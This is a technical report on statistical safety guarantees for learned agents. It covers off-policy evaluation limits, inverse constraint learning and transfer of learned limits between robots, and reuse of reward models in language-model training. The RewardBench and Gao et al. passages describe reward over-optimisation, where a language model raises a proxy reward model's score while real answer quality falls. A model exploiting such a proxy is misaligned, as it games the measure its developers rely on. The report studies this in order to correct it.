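When there are too many states to list, engineers usually describe them by d features and often assume that a policy's value is a weighted sum of these features. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) examines the case where this assumption is exactly right for every policy and the records cover all the features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression then works well for a single decision. But the paper proves that some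 problems with H decisions in a row require on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

The problem in their proof has H levels. When d = 8, each level has four ordinary states, which appear in the records, and one special state, which doesn't. The new policy starts in the special state on the first level and moves only through special states. The features of a special state are half the sum of the features of the four ordinary states, so its value must be twice the value of taking a certain action in any one of them. That action leads to the special state on the next level, so each special state has twice the value of the special state on the next level.

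Over 20 levels, this doubling turns an average reward of about one millionth in the ordinary states at the bottom into a value of 1 at the top. If the average reward at the bottom is exactly zero, the value at the top is also zero. Each reward there is either +1 or −1, so telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 4²⁰ observations, or about a trillion.

Evenly covered features therefore can't replace records of the states that the new policy visits. Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that avoid the problem. The first is that the records are close to what the new policy would produce, so errors don't multiply from level to level. The second is a stronger assumption about the features, that each backward step of the calculation turns one weighted sum into another. With that assumption and good coverage, the number of records needed no longer grows exponentially.

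The other lower bound concerns an old policy that has memory and sees only part of the world. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs an example in which an agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step, the agent can stay in its lane or pass through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular lane. At the end, it receives a reward with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other.

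This world has two possible versions that differ only in which lane the agent enters if it chooses "stay" on the first step. The new policy always stays, so its value is 1/4 in one version and 3/4 in the other.

The old policy picks its first action at random. Until it has used a gate, it stays with probability 2/3 at each later step, and afterwards it favours the gate it used last. Passing through a gate erases the effect of the first step, so the rest of the run looks the same in both versions of the world. Only runs without a gate are informative, and they make up (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2) of all runs of H steps. The table shows how many runs the best possible estimator needs to be right 90% of the time.

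| Steps per run | Share of old runs without a gate | Runs of the old policy needed | Runs of the new policy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 | 7 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 | 7 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,000 | 143,982 | 7 |

This estimator is even given both versions of the world in advance and only has to pick between them. The records also look good by common standards, since the old policy takes every action with a probability of at least 1/6 and, after the first step, spends at least a third of its time in each lane. The task is still difficult because the old policy almost never behaves for a whole run the way the new policy does on every run.

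Language-model agents typically meet both conditions, because they choose their actions from the whole transcript so far and see only part of the world. The theorem describes a worst case, which Jajoo does not present as typical. But it means checking coverage one state and one action at a time is not enough for agents with memory.

### Small changes to an existing policy

These lower bounds leave room for evaluating policies that stay close to the old one. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study policies defined as adjustments to whatever the old policy does. An example from medicine is to advise older people to exercise a little more than they already do. One type, the tilting policy, multiplies the old probability of each action by a chosen factor and rescales:

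$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \frac{u(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'} u(a')\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a'\mid s)}$$

If two actions are equally likely and have factors of 1.5 and 1, the first action's probability rises from 50% to 60%. The new policy never takes an action the old one couldn't take, and the designer controls how far the probabilities move.

Kallus and Uehara prove that the mean squared error of the best estimators is then at most of the order

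$$\frac{C\,C'\,R_{\max}^{2}\,H^{2}}{n}$$

where n is the number of recorded runs, R_max is the largest reward in one step, C limits the ratio of action probabilities and C′ limits the ratio of state visits. If C and C′ stay the same, doubling the length of the runs requires about four times as many records, instead of squaring the number as exponential growth would.

The designer sets C directly, but C′ depends on the environment. If the robot reaches a dangerous state only by taking the first action 20 times in a row, the change from 50% to 60% makes that state about 38 times as likely (1.2²⁰). The result also depends on the Markov assumption. Kallus and Uehara show that without this assumption, the error again grows exponentially with the length of the run, even for small adjustments.

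An engineer could change an old policy into a very different one in small steps, collecting new records after each. The engineer would have to run every intermediate policy, but each would differ only slightly from one that already has records. A new robot body or an unrelated language model usually can't be introduced this gradually.

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, offer a way to judge whether a particular set of records is good enough. They study a standard method that assumes the new policy's value is a weighted sum of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring constants and smaller terms, its error is at most

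$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\phi}\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where V_max is the largest possible value and n is now the number of recorded steps. C_φ, which they call feature-dynamics coverage, measures how badly the records suit the new policy. If C_φ is 100, the engineer needs 100 times as many records for the same precision as when it is 1.

One way to understand C_φ is to fit the best linear rule for predicting the next step's features under the new policy, apply it repeatedly from the starting state, and add up the discounted results. C_φ is large if this total points in directions that are rare in the records or grows very large. In Wang and colleagues' example with d = 8, the predicted features double at each level, while the true ones stay the same size.

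C_φ is small in cases researchers already knew were manageable, such as when the records are close to what the new policy would produce. An engineer can also estimate C_φ from the records, though the error bound is then somewhat looser. But if the value isn't a weighted sum of the features, a low C_φ doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

### What a high-confidence bound can certify

A designer can build such a bound into training. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and a probability δ, then returns a policy that falls below that minimum with probability at most δ. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) applies the 2015 bound when a recommender system gains new actions. Unrecorded actions add nothing to the bound,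 so a policy can use them only while its recorded actions earn enough reward to keep the bound above the minimum.

Such a bound applies to the average performance of one fixed policy, under the conditions in which the old policy made the records. It no longer applies if the agent keeps learning after the test. Testing many candidates also weakens the guarantee. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Jiang and Li add that the records used for the test must be separate from those used to train the policy.

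The guarantee also depends on the situations the agent meets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a statistical test to put an upper limit on a measure of how harmful a language model's answers are, but the limit holds only if users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts. People who try to provoke harmful answers change that distribution.

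A wide interval means that the records can't show whether the new agent is safe or dangerous, so the engineer has to find other data or make stronger assumptions. *PERRY* (2025) calculates confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, which could help where real records are scarce.

Checking the training data is not enough to show that a policy is safe either. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) distinguishes a certificate for a dataset, which is available before training, from a bound on the finished policy, which requires running the policy. With its method for selecting safer training data, policies exceeded their cost budget about two thirds less often. But three statistics about the selected data each explained only about a tenth of the variation in the policies' costs, too little to identify the unsafe policies beforehand.

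Trials of the new policy avoid the coverage problem, and a few supervised runs can be more useful than a large archive, as in Jajoo's corridor. Trials are much less useful for detecting rare harm. After 100 runs without a failure, an engineer can rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but that limit is still 300 times the rate of 1 in 10,000.

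## Do limits inferred from one agent's behaviour hold for another?

A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whatever its task, but people usually leave such limits unstated, and it's hard to write them all down in advance. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer limits from the behaviour of an expert who already respects them. If the expert passes up an action that would have earned more reward, a limit probably ruled it out.

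Like off-policy evaluation, inverse constraint learning starts from records of one agent's behaviour, but it uses them to infer what that agent was avoiding. Ideally, the result is a cost function that any agent can use.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with two bridges to show how a limit can be inferred from behaviour. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the route over the lower bridge is shorter. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so a learner trained there takes the lower bridge. By comparing the two routes, an engineer can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

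This only works if the engineer knows the reward. Otherwise, the expert might have taken the detour just because they like the upper bridge. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that many combinations of rewards and limits can account for the same demonstrations, so most algorithms take the reward as given and infer only the limit.

### How the inference works

The usual algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, a learner finds the policy with the highest reward under the current estimate of the limit, ĉ. In the second, the algorithm changes ĉ so that it separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's as sharply as possible. With K tasks, the two steps are

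$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi,\hat{c}) \le \delta$$

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^{E}, c)\Big]$$

J(π, f) is the expected total of f when an agent follows policy π. For task k, r_k is the reward and π_k^E is the expert's policy. δ is a small tolerance, and 𝒞 is the set of limits the designer is willing to consider.

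In the first round on the bridges there is no limit, so the learner takes the lower bridge. The expert never takes that bridge, so the second step assigns it a high cost. In the next round the learner takes the upper bridge, as the expert does, and the algorithm can stop. In the full algorithm, the second step compares the expert with the learner's policies from all rounds so far, which keeps ĉ from losing hazards identified in earlier rounds.

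Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, a policy trained under one of the inferred limits earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true limit hardly more than the expert. This holds even if the inferred limit differs from the true one, because the proof concerns only the task and environment of the demonstrations. It therefore doesn't show that the inferred limit would work for a different task or robot.

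### Why many limits fit the same behaviour

If two limits differ only in states that the expert never visits, the demonstrations can't show which is right, so an algorithm can infer a limit that is too strict or too loose.

One error is forbidding too much. Many algorithms reward the learner for acting somewhat randomly, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach. The second step can then distinguish the learner from the expert by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, including walking through a harmless meadow beside the path. A robot with a goal in the meadow could not use such a limit.

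To avoid this, many algorithms look for the smallest limit that explains the expert's behaviour, which can forbid too little. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what all such limits have in common. In slightly simplified notation, each has the form

$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\,A^{E}(s,a) + V_c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_c(s')\big]$$

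A^E(s,a) is the extra reward an agent would get by taking action a once and then acting like the expert, compared with acting like the expert throughout. The factor ζ can't be negative but is otherwise largely arbitrary. V_c is the expert's expected future cost, which is zero if the limit is hard.

A hard limit of this form penalises only actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's. Suppose there is a third bridge, much longer than the others, with a crocodile under it. The expert would avoid it for its length alone, so the smallest limit leaves it open, and a new agent whose goal lies just beyond it will walk across. The formula also depends on the expert's policy and on the dynamics, through both A^E and the expectation over the next state s′.

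Demonstrations of several tasks make a learner less likely to forbid something safe or allow something unsafe. An expert who enters a meadow to fetch something shows that the meadow is harmless, and an expert who takes a longer route to a goal instead of crossing a bridge shows that something is wrong with the bridge. Kim and colleagues therefore learn one limit from all the tasks together, assuming that the dynamics and the true limit are the same in each.

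They also calculate how many tasks would determine the limit completely. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. The limit is a flat boundary in that space, and determining it takes as many points as there are dimensions. A grid of 100 squares with five actions therefore needs 500 different expert policies, none of them a mixture of the others, and the limit must reduce the reward each expert can get.

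Kim and colleagues call this condition strong, and nobody will meet it for a real kitchen. In practice, designers restrict the set 𝒞 instead. When Kim and colleagues allowed only simple types of limit, they recovered the true one on some simulated control tasks. With neural networks they could still match the expert's safety and performance, but that doesn't show the limit was correct elsewhere.

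### Transfer to other layouts and bodies

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) describes a mild test of transfer. The researchers used 50 demonstrations on a grid to infer penalties for certain actions and for squares of certain colours. They then moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares. An algorithm that began with the old penalties learned faster from 50 new demonstrations than one that began without them, and its final results were better. The test doesn't show how well the old penalties would have worked without the new demonstrations.

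Anwar and colleagues inferred a limit from 45 expert runs of one simulated robot, then used it to train two other agents. The robot, called the "ant", has four legs and a state described by 113 numbers. It earns reward for moving away from its starting point, and it moves backwards more easily than forwards, but the limit forbids positions more than 3 units behind the start.

One agent was the same ant with two of its legs disabled. The other was a simple "point" robot that earns reward for circling the starting point at a distance of 10 units, so the limit cuts off part of its circle. The point robot has no legs, and most of the ant's 113 numbers don't apply to it, so for this transfer the researchers inferred the limit again from the ant's position alone.

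Both agents reached expert-level performance. Limits from two other methods also prevented violations, but were so restrictive that agents received less reward than those trained with no limit, whose runs ended at the first violation. One of these methods had done as well as the new method on the original ant, so good results on the demonstrator's body are weak evidence that a limit will transfer.

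Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using ten random seeds where Anwar and colleagues had used five. Their method did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method, and much better than two others, on both reward and violations. Both papers show their transfer results as learning curves, without exact figures.

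The newer method is designed for environments where chance affects outcomes. In a small grid where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, its reward fell only slightly as the randomness increased, while the method of Anwar and colleagues began to fail. This matters for reuse because an algorithm that doesn't account for chance can treat an unlucky outcome as the agent's choice.

In both ant transfers, though, the limit was a line on the floor. Baert and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly use limits on location. A robot that can stop almost at once needs only the line's location, but a fast or heavy robot also needs its own braking distance.

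### The inferred limit includes the demonstrator's dynamics

In the earlier example, the car with the weaker brakes needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. An expert driving it would never go that fast within 40 metres of the wall. An algorithm that infers limits from what the expert avoids will therefore forbid all such states, although the only failure is hitting the wall.

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the demonstrator's unsafe set rather than the failure set.

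An expert who avoids the failure set behaves in the same way as one who avoids the whole unsafe set. Failure is inevitable from the unsafe set, so an expert who never fails never enters it. An expert who avoids the unsafe set also avoids the failure set, which is part of it. Demonstrations of safe behaviour alone therefore can't show which set the expert meant to avoid.

The second part of the proof follows the algorithm through one round. The learner starts without a limit and with a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert, who also acts with some randomness, visits every state outside the unsafe set and none inside it. If ρ(s) is how often a policy visits state s, the function that best separates the two is

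$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

This is infinite wherever the expert never goes, which is exactly the unsafe set.

A real expert doesn't visit every safe state. With several tasks, the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states collectively. Any safe states they miss make the inferred set of unsafe states even larger.

Qadri and colleagues compare the result to learning a value function instead of the intended reward function. In this report's terms, an engineer who expects a cost function gets something closer to a safety value function, which is valid for any task but only one set of dynamics.

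They tested this on the two simulated vehicles mentioned earlier. Each drives forward at a base speed of 0.6, and its controls can change that speed by up to 1.5 for the agile car and 0.7 for the less agile one. The same numbers limit how fast each can turn. A disturbance pushes the cars by up to 0.6 along each axis. Facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85, but the less agile car can reverse at only 0.1.

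The researchers trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal for each car and ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on the demonstrations. Each inferred region resembled the unsafe set the researchers had computed separately for that car. For the agile car, the unsafe set nearly matched the obstacle itself. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

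Qadri and colleagues observe that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, for which the unsafe set and the failure set are almost the same. This may explain why the problem went unnoticed for some time. The success of the ant transfers is consistent with their observation.

### Moving a limit between cars

The effect of applying one car's limit to another depends on which car is more agile. If the demonstrator is less agile, the new car has to avoid states it could easily escape. In some cases this leaves no solution. For example, if the demonstrator can't safely drive between two pillars, its limit forbids every other car from doing so too.

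If the demonstrator is agile enough to avoid any obstacle at the last moment, the limit inferred from its behaviour is just the failure set. Qadri and colleagues show that a less agile car can still learn the right behaviour from this limit if its policy is trained to respect it over the whole journey. The policy itself has to learn that driving at 20 m/s within 40 metres of the wall leads to a crash.

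A safety filter might instead use the limit only as a last-moment check, braking when the car is about to enter a forbidden state. Qadri and colleagues don't analyse this use, so the calculations in the table are inferences from the braking example, not results from their paper. In each row, the car that receives the limit brakes at 5 m/s² and approaches the wall at 20 m/s.

| Demonstrator's braking | Distance to the wall that the limit requires at 20 m/s | Policy trained under the limit | Limit used only as a last-moment check |
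|---|---|---|---|
| Stops instantly | 0 m | Brakes by 40 m | Hits the wall at 20 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Brakes by 40 m | Hits the wall at about 12 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | Brakes by 40 m | Stops just before the wall |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | Brakes by 50 m | Stops 10 m short |

A limit inferred from the most agile demonstrator's behaviour is ideal for training but useless as a last-moment check. An engineer therefore can't tell which demonstrator is best without knowing how the limit will be used.

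The second row also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Qadri and colleagues expect too much caution when a limit from a moderately agile car is applied to a clumsier one. In the table, the policy trained under such a limit brakes at 40 metres, as it should. This seems to hold generally, because if the clumsier car can't escape from any state that defeats the demonstrator, a policy that plans ahead avoids those states anyway, and forbidding them changes nothing. Errors in a limit learned from data may still make it too cautious.

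To plan ahead, an agent has to give enough weight to crashes many steps away. The car needs 4 seconds to stop, which is 40 steps if it makes ten decisions per second. A learner with a discount factor as low as that of Srinivasan and colleagues' critic would effectively ignore a crash that far ahead. With the transferred limit, the new agent doesn't have to discover what the hazard is, but it still has to learn how to avoid it by practising with its own dynamics, in a simulator or somewhere crashes do little harm.

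### Demonstrations under several dynamics

A learned limit depends on the dynamics under which the demonstrations were collected, so Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under many different dynamics. An engineer would learn a separate limit for each, then forbid only the states that every limit excludes. These states should come close to the failure set. Qadri and colleagues have not tested the idea.

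In the braking example, the intersection of the limits for 4, 5 and 8 m/s² is the limit for 8 m/s². If one demonstrator is more agile than the others in every way, the others add nothing. Intersection helps more when the demonstrators have different strengths. For instance, one car might escape some states by braking and another might escape others by swerving, so only the states that neither can escape would remain forbidden.

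Errors are a greater concern, because a dangerous state drops out of the intersection if just one limit misses it. If five limits each independently miss 5% of the failure set, the intersection misses 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The engineer could instead require only a majority of the limits to agree, though this would make the estimate somewhat more cautious. With a good estimate of the failure set, the engineer could then compute the unsafe set for the new machine's own dynamics and use it for last-moment checks.

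Better evidence comes from the related problem of inferring rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's reward from behaviour, whereas reward models for language models learn from people's judgements of answers. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour under one set of dynamics, but earlier work showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets can be enough to tell the rewards apart. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the dynamics for each demonstration.

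Their algorithm first goes through the available dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then asks for demonstrations under the dynamics where they should be most informative. A demonstration reveals a part of the reward only if changing that part would change what the expert does, so the algorithm looks for dynamics under which the expert's behaviour depends strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

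Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that, under new dynamics P, a policy trained on the inferred reward falls short of the best possible one by at most about

$$\frac{d_{\star}\,d_U}{n\,m} + g_{\perp}(P)\,B_{\theta}^{2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. There are n rounds with m demonstrations each, d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, d_⋆ is a related measure that also reflects noise, and B_θ limits the size of the weights. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

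The second term doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. It measures how much the best behaviour under P depends on parts of the reward that cannot be inferred under any of the available dynamics. For example, if no demonstrator could reach the far side of a river, a new robot that can swim could not learn from any number of demonstrations whether it is safe there.

In one experiment, the researchers generated worlds with 20 states and five actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics. They tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the worst shortfall in value, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly diverse" sets, all the dynamics differed from one another about equally, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets some were much more alike than others.

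| How the demonstrations were chosen | Evenly diverse dynamics | Unevenly diverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By the algorithm after a first phase in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the benefit came from having several dynamics when they were evenly diverse, and choosing among them carefully added little. The choice mattered more when they were unevenly diverse. The version that skipped the first phase performed best, although the proof requires that phase.

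In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, letting the algorithm choose which mazes the expert demonstrated worked as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better or worse than the others.

Villin and colleagues worked only with small worlds and inferred rewards, not limits. Their guarantee concerns total reward, so a policy could come close to the best possible value and still occasionally break a hard limit. Varied dynamics probably make inferred limits more transferable, as they do inferred rewards, but this is still untested.

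### Separating the limit from the task

An inferred limit can also contain traces of the task. If every demonstration moves a tray to the right, an algorithm may conclude that moving left is forbidden. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, address this by treating the expert's behaviour as the result of two rewards:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{limit}}$$

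Their method infers the total r from the demonstrations. It then attributes as much of the expert's behaviour as possible to the task and treats the rest as the limit. The designer doesn't need to know the exact task reward, but must list the features it may depend on. For carrying a tray, these are the positions of the tray and the goal. The tilt of the object on the tray is not on the list, so a penalty for tilting must be part of the limit.

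The researchers collected 32 demonstrations in which a simulated robot carried a bar-shaped object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. They then trained new policies under the limit inferred from these demonstrations and tested them in 6,000 environments with three types of object. The success rate reached 89.1%, and with new objects it was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method, from Anwar and colleagues.

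That method did about as well as some of the others when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues suggest that its limit still contained parts of the old task. A separate test in 100 simple reaching environments supports this. The limits from their own method had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while those from the other methods correlated strongly with it.

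The method also worked for limits other than tilt, such as staying within a narrow range of distances from a curved wall or pressing hard enough while wiping a surface. It had the lowest violation rate in all three simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, a limit learned with the bar-shaped object also worked for a T-shaped one.

A new object also changes the dynamics, because it slides and tips differently. The limit probably still held because it concerned the object's angle, which means the same for a bar and a T. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest expressing limits in features that don't depend on the dynamics and that the new system can match. Choosing such features takes some knowledge of what makes a situation dangerous. The researchers had also defined 15 degrees as the true limit for every object. A tall vase might topple at 8 degrees, and no demonstration with the bar could have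 revealed that.

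## Do reward models still work when the model being trained changes?

Language model developers usually rely on reward models trained on comparisons between answers, and seldom infer limits from demonstrations. Many of these reward models are free to download, which makes it easy to try one on a new language model. The evidence is fairly good for using a reward model to choose among the new model's answers, but much weaker for using it to train that model.

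### Choosing answers and changing the model

A developer usually starts from an existing language model, the base model, and changes its output from text to a single score. Each training example is a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13.

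Best-of-N sampling, the lighter method in Korniak and colleagues' robot experiments, works the same way for text. The language model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model. It writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the probability of the rest. Most developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training:

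$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Choosing the best of 16 answers makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely as before, since each attempt has only the original chance of producing it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so after enough updates, an answer the model almost never gave can become its usual one. The reward model may never have been trained on anything similar.

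Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller reward model to imitate it. When a language model trains on the smaller model's scores, those scores keep rising, but after a while the quality of the answers stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on the 2023 study. Later work mostly takes over-optimisation as given and looks for its causes.

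### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of these, a reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The safety area has 450 prompts, each with one answer that declines appropriately and three that comply.

For the first use, best-of-N sampling, one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers correlated with the reward models' benchmark scores at 0.87. A developer choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling can therefore learn a lot from its benchmark score.

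The seven tests cover mathematics, code, factual recall, general reasoning, following instructions and open-ended chat. They measure correctness and, in the chat test, general preference. None measures harm, so the 0.87 doesn't show that a high-scoring reward model would pick safer answers. The benchmark's safety questions do directly test how a reward model scores refusals.

The correlation also comes from many reward models but only one policy. Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models, but so many of those models' 16 answers were correct that using a reward model to choose among them made little difference.

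For the second use, they trained the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning 17 times, each time with a different reward model. The results are averages over nine tasks, with no separate figure for safety. Before this training, the model scored 54.1.

| Reward model | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
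| The same, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama were the best of the 17 at choosing answers, but training with them barely improved the Tulu model. Among the nine matched reward models, even the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the result by about 6 points.

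Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on different base models but trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Reinforcement learning with the Llama-based reward model led to a score of 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the two Tulu-based ones. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty.

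This was a small change of base model, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both further-trained versions of the same Llama model. The researchers used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the Tulu model, so they didn't test less closely related models.

They advise developers to reuse a good reward model's data and training method instead of the finished network. This implies that the reusable part of a reward model is mostly its collection of comparisons.

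Using the same recipe with a different base model doesn't guarantee the same safety judgement. Malik and colleagues built reward models on several base models, using one combined set of comparisons. The best one built on Tulu 8B SFT got 89.8% of the safety questions right, compared with 89.6% for the best one built on Llama 8B Instruct and only 79.8% for the best one built on Qwen 7B Instruct. A developer who follows the recipe with a new base model therefore has to test the new reward model's safety judgements.

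### Answers unlike the training data

Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to about 100 words and shorter ones beyond that. A reward model trained on comparisons between a language model's summaries of 40 to 80 words learns that longer is better, which is correct for every summary in its data. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model's summaries longer, and the reward model still scores the longest ones highest when they reach 200 words.

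Ackermann and colleagues treat over-optimisation as this kind of distribution shift. A reward model can't represent human judgement perfectly, so training fits it best to the answers that are common in its data. They show that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may not produce the reward model that best fits a later version's answers.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. If L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training data, its error in estimating the new policy's average reward is at most

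$$C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

C measures coverage. Suppose 4% of the answers in the training data are long, but 80% of the new policy's answers are. Then C² = 0.04 × (0.80/0.04)² + 0.96 × (0.20/0.96)², or about 16, so C is about 4. A typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore become an error of 0.20 in the average.

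Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. Both changes can degrade a reward model's performance at once when it is moved to a new language model with new users.

The formula helps explain why reward models hold up better under best-of-N sampling than under reinforcement learning. If the reward model was trained on answers from the same policy that is being sampled, choosing the best of 16 answers can't raise C² above 16, so C is at most 4. C can keep growing during reinforcement learning.

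However, C depends only on the data and the policy, so it is the same for the Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models trained on the same comparisons. A difference in coverage therefore can't explain why the Llama-based one was the worse teacher.

### Correcting for the shift

The correction that Ackermann and colleagues propose is importance sampling, applied to the reward model's training data. Suppose π₁ is the language model that wrote the answers and π_i is its current version. Each comparison then gets the weight

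$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

The chance that a person prefers one answer to the other is the same whichever model wrote them, so it cancels. The developer trains the language model for a while, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and continues, without anyone having to label new answers. At each stage, the current language model also becomes the reference for the KL penalty.

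The researchers tested this on summaries and short chat answers, with a large reward model as the judge, so the results concern general preference. On summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after three corrected stages, averaged over three runs. A different model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its win rate from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chat.

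It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the weights. Weights for whole answers vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the reference model for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Much of the improvement seems to come from letting the language model move further, one stage at a time. But weakening the KL penalty alone did not match the full method.

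The correction also requires the probability that the original language model gave to each answer in the comparisons. Someone who downloads a reward model will often lack these probabilities. The Tulu comparisons, for example, contain answers from many different models. The method therefore suits developers who update their own reward model better than those who reuse someone else's.

### When accurate scores teach nothing

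A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be ineffective for training. Suppose two language models each write four answers to the same prompt, and one reward model scores all eight, ranking each set of four correctly.

| | Worst answer | Second worst | Second best | Best answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
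| Model B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.00025 |

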